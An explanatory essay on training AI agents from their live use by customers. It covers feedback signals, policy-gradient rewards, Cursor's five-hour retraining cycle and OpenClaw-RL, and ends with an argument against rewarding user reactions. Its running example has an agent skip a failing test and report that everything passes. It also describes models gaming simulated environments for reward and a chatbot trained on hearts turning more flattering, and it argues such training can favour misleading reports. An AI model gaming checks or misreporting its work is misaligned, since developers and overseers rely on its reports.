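# Training AI agents on their live use: methods, arguments and risks

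## How an agent's work for users becomes training data

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as searching a codebase, editing files, running commands or operating a web browser. It reads what each action returned and picks the next one, often taking many steps before the user sees a result. The company that offers the agent can record all of this, along with what the user did afterwards. It can then turn the user's reaction into a score and train the next version of the model on the scored record. A company that releases the new version, records its use and trains again is running a live training loop.

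Training means changing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next word or action. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.

### One session from request to commit

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that the monthly sales export drops its last row, and asks for a fix. The agent searches the project for the export code, reads the file and runs the project's tests, one of which fails. It then sets the failing test to be skipped, runs the tests again and reports that everything passes. The developer replies that the test was right and the code is wrong. The agent restores the test, corrects a loop that stopped one row early, and reruns the tests, which all pass. The developer renames a variable, keeps the rest of the edit and commits it, saving it to the project's permanent history.

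That whole record is a trajectory. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a trajectory into steps, each with a state, an action and a reward. The state is the model's input, which includes the request, the files it has read and the output of earlier commands. The action is the model's output. The reward is a number for how good the step was, though many real tasks provide only one reward, at the end. The log of the export session contains every state and action but no reward, so somebody at the company has to decide what number the session deserves. Much of the dispute over live training is about that decision.

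Real sessions are at least as untidy as this one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, with corrections, rejections and reports of failure. These users were early adopters working in public, and others may well push back less often because they are more patient or less attentive.

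### What can serve as a signal

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is whatever the company infers from behaviour, such as the developer's objection, the edit that stayed in place and the commit in the export session. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it is so scarce that anyone who wants a lot of data ends up relying on implicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chat assistant for signs of displeasure and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones.

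Behaviour is ambiguous, though. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because it is good or to complain about it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with an open-source code editor in which pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion and ten seconds without pressing it counts as rejecting it. A developer who stopped to answer the phone would be recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

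Code survival seems to be a more reliable signal, though the measured rate depends on the counting method. In the SWE-chat sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, or 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself overwrote. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, the 59.4% figure rises to 65.0%, but Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent's work was better there or the users checked it less closely. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared the lifespans of agent-written and human-written code in 88 ways, using 854,139 lines from 215 projects. For agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but not its direction. For the autonomous agent Devin, the method determined whether agent-written or human-written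 code appeared to last longer.

On present evidence, a company could only partly replace users' reactions by having a second language model grade each session. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models conversations up to and including the assistant's answer, and asked them to predict whether the real user had reacted well or badly. The best model was right 75.3% of the time but caught only 61.5% of the bad reactions, and all 26 leaned towards predicting a good one. Newer models may do better, but these errors suggest that users' reactions contain information that a model judge misses.

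Some reactions also show what the agent should have done differently. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these directive signals from evaluative ones. After each action, a second model reads the resulting user reply, test result or error message and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model condenses it into a hint. The trainers then compute how the agent's model would have responded if it had seen the hint, and train it to respond more like that without the hint. Most turns yield a score, but far fewer yield a usable hint. The personal-agent experiments used simulated users, so it remains unclear how well the method handles people who are vague or wrong. Using logs of real conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from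 the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Imitation, fault-finding and reinforcement

A company can do three rather different things with such records, and public argument often runs them together.

It can imitate the good ones. From the export session, it would take the corrected loop, including the developer's choice of variable name, and train the model to produce that text in response to the original request. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, did this at Tencent with a code-completion tool, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Their software recorded where the tool had made a suggestion, waited until the programmer moved on, and took the code then in that place as the right answer. A second model trimmed the text to a size that a person can check in seconds, and filters removed broken code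 and stray passwords. Training used 50,000 of these samples. Over five months, while the team kept revising the pipeline, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. That is a large gain for a modest dataset, though code completion is a much simpler job than an agent's. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a developer leaves behind may be a quick hack that nobody would want a model to copy.

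The company can also look for faults in the agent's work and write tests for them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions for cases where the agent's actions diverged from what the developer wanted. Hong and colleagues built 7,400 test cases from the logs of users who had opted in, mostly using requests where the assistant's response had disappointed the user. The company could likewise use the export session to check whether the next model also skips the failing test. Finding and testing for faults doesn't change the model's weights unless the company then trains the model to avoid them.

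Reinforcement learning changes the weights, as imitation does. It needs a reward and a rule for making high-reward behaviour more common, but no example of the right answer.

### The policy-gradient rule

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book, covers the standard rule, the policy gradient. For whole trajectories it can take this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

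Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those weights. $J(\theta)$ is the model's average reward, so the left-hand side is the direction to move the weights to raise that average fastest. On the right, $\tau$ is one trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the average reward of a trajectory. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. $\mathbb{E}$, with its subscript, is an average over trajectories that this same model produced.

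The difference $R(\tau)-b$, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose a session earns 1 if it ends in a commit and 0 otherwise, and 60% of sessions end in a commit, so $b$ is 0.6. The export session earned 1, so its advantage is 0.4, and the update makes every action in it somewhat more likely. A session that the user abandons earns 0, so its advantage is −0.6, and its actions become less likely. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) explains that subtracting the baseline reduces noise and keeps the direction of the update correct on average.

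But "every action" includes the one that skipped the failing test. With a single reward at the end, the rule cannot distinguish that mistake from its repair. The error averages out over thousands of sessions if skipping tests makes a commit less likely, which may not be the case where users do not check the work. Luo and colleagues partly address this by rewarding intermediate steps, such as a tool call that returns without an error, but somebody has to choose the size of those rewards too.

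The choice of reward affects how readily a model acts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward for a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit: 0.75 if the user accepts, −0.25 if the user rejects, and 0 if the tool shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%, a threshold that follows from the reward and isn't written into the model. If the reward were 0.25 for an acceptance and −0.75 for a rejection, the threshold would be 75%.

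### Why the records have to be fresh

The subscript under $\mathbb{E}$ means that the average runs over trajectories from the model in training. Each update changes that model, so earlier records no longer match it exactly. Records from the current version are called on-policy data. Yesterday's records come from a slightly different model, and the difference is much larger for records from last spring.

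Trainers can correct for a small gap between the old model and the new one. They multiply each old action's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, so an action that has become twice as likely counts double. Lambert covers this ratio, called the importance ratio. When the two models drift too far apart, a handful of actions get enormous ratios and the estimate becomes very noisy. Trainers also can't use the ratio to learn how users would react to something the old model never did. For that, they need to release the new model and observe users' reactions. This is one reason Cursor releases a checkpoint of its coding agent as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

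### KTO: learning from single ratings

Some methods are less demanding. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrive gradually, from whichever version each user had. They don't fit the usual methods of learning from human preferences, because a user who clicks thumbs-down has seen only one answer, while those methods require pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which one a person preferred.

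In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for labels of this kind. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point and feel losses more sharply. In KTO, the trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model. Training makes answers with a thumbs-up more probable than they are under the frozen copy, and answers with a thumbs-down less probable. The reference point is the model's overall drift from the copy, and only a change beyond that drift counts, so the model gains nothing by making good and bad answers alike more probable.

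An S-shaped curve flattens the effect at both extremes, so an answer hardly changes the weights if the model already favours or disfavours it much more than the copy does. This gives some protection against accidental clicks, but it also means the model can learn little from examples that are difficult and correct.

Two further settings control how much weight good and bad examples get. They are equal by default, but trainers can raise one when its label is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples for one 7-billion-parameter model, raised the weight of the remaining good ones, and still got better results than with DPO (direct preference optimization), a standard method that learns from pairs of responses. However, their labels came mostly from splitting up the pairs in research datasets, and clicks from people in the middle of a job are probably noisier.

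### Real users and simulated environments

Companies mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, which are copies of a computer or a website with no real user in them. Engineers can reset these copies and run the same task repeatedly. One popular family of training methods depends on this repetition because it uses the average reward of several attempts at one request as the baseline $b$. In live use, a real user makes the request only once. Xu and Ding use one attempt at a time by keeping a running estimate of how often the model succeeds on each prompt, but their method still assumes that the prompt will recur. Training on live use therefore needs a baseline drawn from something broader, such as a separate model that predicts the reward.

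A trainer also cannot replay the recording with a new agent. If the new agent never skips the test, the developer's complaint about skipping it makes no sense. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tried to solve this by having a language model play the recorded user, working from a list of what that user wanted and what prompted each request. They tested it on 89 real sessions, with one agent told to repeat whatever the user had objected to and another told to avoid it. The agent that avoided those actions did better in 66.3% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Three other simulators did no better than chance.

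Mistakes can also do more harm in live use than in a copy, where deleting a folder hurts no one. The policy-gradient rule can only compare actions that the model takes, so the model has to vary its behaviour, and some variations will be bad. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, survey systems that learn from people, in medicine and teaching among other fields, and find that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits experiments. People's needs also change from one release to the next, so what the model learned earlier may no longer apply.

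The user is also part of the environment, like the file system. The developer in the export session committed the code only after reading the agent's report and deciding whether to believe it. A more persuasive report could have made a commit more likely, so a reward based on commits could rise even though the code was no better.

There are roughly three views on what to do about this. Some people think companies should train on live use, because an agent can learn things from real tasks and corrections that it can't learn from any simulation. Others think companies should never train an agent to get better reactions from users, because it can do that without doing better work. A third group would let companies train on live use only with limits on which records they use and how.

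## The case for training on live use

People who favour training on live use start from the problem that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. An engineer can put a software project on a virtual machine, let an agent edit the files and run the tests, and get much the same results as on a real laptop. Nobody has a comparable copy of the developer in the export session, who noticed the skipped test and objected. Jackson and colleagues make this argument on behalf of Cursor, whose code editor is now called Grok Build. They accept that simulated environments have worked very well for coding agents. But real users are still unfamiliar to a model trained in those environments when it is released, and simulating users introduces errors of its own. Training on real sessions removes that mismatch because the model learns in the setting where it will be used.

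In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a related case against relying on paid annotators. Users have a purpose, remember the model's earlier attempts and find out whether the answer worked, while annotators judge an isolated answer to someone else's question. Annotation also grows only as fast as its budget, whereas users' reactions grow with use.

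The same reasoning supports training specialised agents. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer, its coding agent, for organisations whose code differs from the norm. Those organisations' own sessions would contain examples of that code, so nobody would have to describe how it differs.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

There is good independent evidence for the mismatch. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the people in its writing style, how much information it gave at once, how it sought clarification, how it reacted to errors, how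 often the agent succeeded with it and how it rated the agent.

Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model simulating a user scored 76.0. The models were too cooperative and too alike, and they gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. They also rated the agent too generously. An agent trained with such simulated users would rarely encounter the objections that make real sessions informative.

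*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a company couldn't correct the results by subtracting the same amount from every score.

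The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were paid to play customers with invented problems, so real customers may differ from the simulators by more, or in other ways. Newer models may make better simulators, though outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how closely it resembles a user.

In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, reports that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation, trying tricks that raise its reward. If he is right, some of what a model learns in simulation will not apply to real use.

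All this supports learning from real users in some form, but it doesn't establish that a reward based on their reactions is a good way to do it. The best evidence for that comes from companies that have tried it.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described Cursor's method, which the company calls real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle begins with a checkpoint of Composer that is already serving users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and Cursor's servers collect these records until they total billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

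Next, Cursor turns the reactions into rewards. It doesn't publish the formula, but Cassano speaks only of signals that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, while Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes. The trainers use the rewards to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights, and produce a new checkpoint.

The new checkpoint could be worse in some way that the reward didn't measure. Cursor therefore checks it for significant regressions with a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own coding benchmark. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

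The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy even then, and that they need large batches to see any progress. With older data, they would also be more likely to push a behaviour too far. For example, if the old model asked too few questions and the new one asks enough, training on the old model's records would still push the new one to ask more.

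To get fresh data in the live loop, however, the trainer has to wait for users to try the current version, and Cassano says this leaves expensive processors idle for long periods. In simulation, by contrast, Cursor runs its agents and its trainer at the same time and tolerates records that are a few updates old.

### What the Composer results measure

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new version or the old one. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and that the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

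Random assignment makes it unlikely that the new version got easier projects or more patient users, so the model itself probably caused the changes. All three changes are in the direction users would want.

The gains are small, though, and hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin of error, the starting rates or how many cycles the gains took. It is also unclear whether 2.28% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If 60% of edits had persisted before, the new figure would be 61.4% under the first reading and 62.3% under the second. A company that repeats the cycle several times a day might accumulate much larger gains, or it might exhaust the easy ones in a week.

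A bigger problem is that edit persistence and dissatisfied replies are probably close to what Cursor rewards. Persistence can rise because the agent writes better code or because it avoids edits that a user might undo. Composer did at one point learn to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The fall in latency also makes the other two figures harder to interpret, since people may complain less when they wait less. A more convincing test would have independent reviewers grade the finished work without knowing which version produced it.

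Cursor has shown that a company can run this loop on a working product and slightly improve its chosen measures. Its figures do not directly test the argument from mismatch. To do that, Cursor would have to spend the same money and computing power on more simulated training and compare the two models.

### The Tab model

Cursor's result for Tab, its tool for predicting a programmer's next edit, is easier to understand. Cursor published it in September 2025, before applying the method to Composer. Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion gets a quick, fairly clear response from the programmer, so Tab suits live training much better than an agent does.

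Jackson and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of unwanted suggestions. One way is to filter the model's output, as GitHub Copilot had done with a small statistical model. This filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor chose to train Tab itself not to produce suggestions that users would reject, because Tab already had a much richer representation of the code than such a filter.

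It used the kind of reward described earlier, with points for an accepted suggestion, a penalty for a rejected one and zero when the model suggests nothing. The production version also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would still accept about 25 but reject 54 instead of 75.

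Tab improved almost entirely by interrupting users less, which is not evidence that it became better at writing code. Fewer interruptions are still valuable to anyone who uses such a tool all day. The result also fits the case for live training well, because the right time to withhold a suggestion depends on the user.

RLinf, a project that develops open-source software for reinforcement learning, built a public version of the method. It uses the ten-second rule mentioned earlier and also counts any other edit by the user as a rejection. One program stores the reactions with the original requests, a second converts the reactions into rewards, and a third updates the model's weights. Because the model makes only one attempt at each request, the trainer uses each suggestion's own reward and caps the size of every update so that a few odd reactions don't change the model too much.

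RLinf didn't have enough users to test this properly, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 in their place. After training on 3,000 Python examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.532 to 6.897 on the test set. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.545. The result is impressive for such a small model, but the same kind of judge supplied the reward and graded the test, and real programmers give less consistent rewards.

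### Learning from the words of a reply

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion gives the trainer one bit of information. A reply can contain far more, and several groups have tried to use it without first reducing it to a number. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have perhaps the simplest method. They show the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's next message included as a look into the future. They don't ask for a new answer. They compute how probable each token of the old answer would have been if the model had known what the user would say next:

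$$A_i=\log q_i-\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ of the answer based on the earlier conversation alone, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives to the same token once the user's next message is included. $A_i$ is an advantage, like reward minus baseline in the policy-gradient rule, but each token has its own. It is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

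In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they get a negative advantage. A single score for the whole answer would have penalised the correct YES too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

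Most of these gains are modest, but the answers in the logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models were trained on complaints about other models' answers. Live training would use complaints about the model's own answers, so supporters can reasonably expect larger gains from it.

### How OpenClaw-RL works

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices. OpenClaw-RL, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, trains the model behind the assistant while people use it. The system learns from the next state, which is whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply, output from a tool, an error message or a change on the screen. Every action has a next state, so the system can learn from each step without waiting for the task to end.

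The judge model scores each action +1, −1 or 0, and can vote several times, with the majority deciding. It is instructed to treat any user request for a change as negative, even a polite one, and any tool result without an error as positive. In the export session, the developer's objection would count against the agent's report that everything passed. But the edit that skipped the failing test would probably score +1, because the tool carried it out without an error.

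The directive part, which turns corrections into hints, works much like Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, except that the judge writes a hint only if it finds a useful correction in the next state. Thanks and passing tests produce a score but no hint. The final objective adds the two parts with equal weight, so a turn without a hint still contributes its score.

A vague or mistaken hint may make the model's own words look very improbable, and the resulting update can be large enough to destabilise training. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues cap the change that any one token can cause. They also generate three hints for each sample and use the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens least. In one set of experiments, the model needed 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences with hints chosen this way, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, and 15.8 with scores and no hints.

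The other half of the work is engineering. Four programs run at the same time, without waiting for one another: one serves the model to users, one runs the environments, one judges past actions and one trains the model. While the model answers a new request, the judging program can process the reaction to the previous answer and the training program can use older answers. New weights reach the serving program only at set points, so users don't have to wait for training. The system also labels each request by session and purpose. It trains on the agent's main responses and tool use, and ignores background work such as organizing its memory.

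### Three simulated people and their homework

Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant with three users, all played by the language model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, with no bold text, numbered lists or boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments, which the researchers identified by phrases such as "well done!". The tasks came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the assistant ran on a model with 4 billion parameters.

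No user mentioned a preference in the first message of a session. The researchers counted the sessions until the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. The system updated the model after every 16 samples. They compared it with training on scores alone, training on hints alone, and two products, Mem0 and Cognee, that store what they learn about a user as text and leave the weights unchanged. The averages over five runs were:

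| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals works clearly better than using either one alone. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster on average than keeping notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for the memory system Mem0. Training did better only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the users' goals are linked, so that progress on one helps with the others. People with conflicting preferences might get the opposite result. One drawback of keeping notes is that the model has to reread them in every session.

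These preferences are also very simple. A short script could check them by looking for bold text or counting tokens, and the simulated users stated their objections consistently. The experiments show that a small model can learn preferences about formatting and length from a few corrections. They don't show whether it can learn to do better work from real users, which the case for live training depends on.

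Wang and colleagues also trained agents without any users, in settings where the agents worked with command lines, screens, code repositories and other tools. In two of these settings, they compared rewarding only the final outcome with also scoring each step. The extra scores raised accuracy on competition mathematics with tools from 0.19 to 0.25, and success at operating a computer through its screen from 0.31 to 0.33. The computer-use result comes from tasks the agent had trained on. Both results support using the next state as a signal, though here it came from machines, which are easier to simulate than users.

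### Meta's experiments with real people

Two projects at Meta address the question more directly, though both study chat assistants and not agents. Jin and colleagues first measured how much usable feedback WildChat contains. They had a language model sort the users' messages, and it classified 26.5% as repeat attempts at a request with some feedback added, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, repeat attempts with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

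Jin and colleagues then had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback. They trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, using DPO and a short summary of the user's past preferences. A second method covered requests with no follow-up. The model produced 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's summary picked the best and worst for training.

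A judge model compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of comparisons, and the version trained on user-guided rewrites won 52.0%. Ten human participants also preferred that version to the starting model in 72.6% of comparisons. But a control model, trained on rewrites made without the user feedback, won 46.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT. So about 14 of the 20 percentage points gained came from training on rewritten answers to real requests, and about 6 came from user feedback on the first attempt.

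A six-point gain is still worth having, and the wider results suggest how to get it. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from only 10. Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues gained 2.5 points on their user-based test when they used the rewrites unfiltered, and 23.4 when they used a reward model to remove bad ones. Users' reactions were useful only when combined with another judgement of quality. Jin and colleagues believe a live loop would bring major further gains, but they used stored logs throughout, so this remains a prediction.

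*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), includes a test on live users. The Meta AI chatbot lets people put a heart on a message, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. A company could use such a predictor to screen new versions before release, without training the chatbot on its predictions.

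They did train on it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to roughly 1,280. The 28% result is much firmer than the 9.7% result, which has a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many.

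The chatbot mostly learned tone from real people. Its messages became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score, from a model trained on annotators' preferences, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the large weight, because people often put a heart on a farewell. The method increases whatever the company chooses to measure, and supporters of live training can fairly reply that hearts are a poor measure of work and that code which stays in a project is a better one.

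### A final stage of training

Even Cursor still relies on simulation. Cassano explains in the Sequoia Capital interview that live training can't create an agent from scratch, because people won't use a bad agent and so won't give feedback. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then on many simulated tasks. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, calls the live stage that followed a "cherry on top". Simulation also lets an agent attempt one task 16 or 128 times, which gives a precise estimate of how well it does.

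Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). The realistic claim is therefore that live use improves an already capable agent in ways that depend on people, such as when it asks questions, how much it changes and how it explains the result.

### Longer tasks

That claim will face a harder test as agents work longer without supervision. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and get feedback from the user only every few hours, or less often. They think this feedback will be "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

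Longer tasks can make users' feedback more reliable but less frequent. A developer who sees one edit to the export code has to guess whether it will help, but one who gets back a finished reporting system can open last month's export and check the last row. An agent that finishes a task every ten minutes can collect 48 judgements in an eight-hour day, while one that works for four hours at a time can collect two. Cassano says that Cursor, which has been trying to shorten its training cycle, will eventually have to lengthen it because feedback will arrive more slowly. The company will then wait longer to see whether a correction to a faulty reward has worked.

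Each judgement also has to cover more actions. Cursor reports that a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, it adopted a technique very similar to OpenClaw-RL's hints. The trainers insert a short reminder where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model, on that turn only, towards what it would have done with the reminder.

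Training on live use works if somebody can locate the agent's mistakes. An error message marks a bad tool call, but a poor design decision in the second hour of a task may go unnoticed until the user sees the result in the fourth. By then the user has several hours of work to check, and may rely on the agent's own summary to judge it.

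## The case against making users' reactions the target

Opponents of training on users' reactions argue that it can favour behaviour that influences the user, as well as behaviour that does the job. Training makes any behaviour that leads to a high reward more common, and in a live training loop the reward comes from a user's reaction, which the agent's words and actions affect. For example, a user who judges four hours of work by the agent's own summary rewards the summary along with the work.

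Training on users' reactions can make an agent less candid even if nobody intends it and the agent has no wish to deceive. Suppose a coding agent often skips a failing test. In half of those sessions it reports the skipped test, and in the other half it reports only that everything passes. Developers commit the code after 50% of the candid reports and 70% of the misleading ones. If a commit earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.6, so candid reports have an average advantage of −0.1 and misleading ones +0.1. The policy-gradient update then makes candid reports rarer. These rates are invented, but any gap in the same direction has the same effect.

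The argument shows only that training on users' reactions can reward influencing users more than doing good work. Such training can't reinforce behaviour that the model never shows, and it would favour candour about a skipped test if developers ran that test before committing the code. How often influence is rewarded more than good work is an empirical question. Some of the relevant theory predates today's agents.

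### Why a stable model need not be a good one

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, because they change the outcome they are meant to predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that people produce while a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, and let the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measure the model's error on one data point $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

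$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The weights appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest such risk. Ordinary retraining looks for something else. It takes the data that the current model produced, treats them as fixed, and finds the best model for them:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

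A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. Its weights $\theta_{PS}$ satisfy

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

so a company that has reached one gains nothing by retraining again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the weights or the data. Finally, the data must not depend too strongly on the model. A change of size $d$ in the weights may shift the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, with $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half,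 and 1 otherwise, so each retraining switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with a single weight $\theta$, where the data point is always $z=\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. With $\gamma=\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, which satisfies the condition for convergence, the best new weight for the current data is 0.75 times the old one, so repeated retraining moves the weight towards 0. But the performative risk is $(0.5-0.75)\theta^2=-0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst available model even though each round improves the fit to the latest data.

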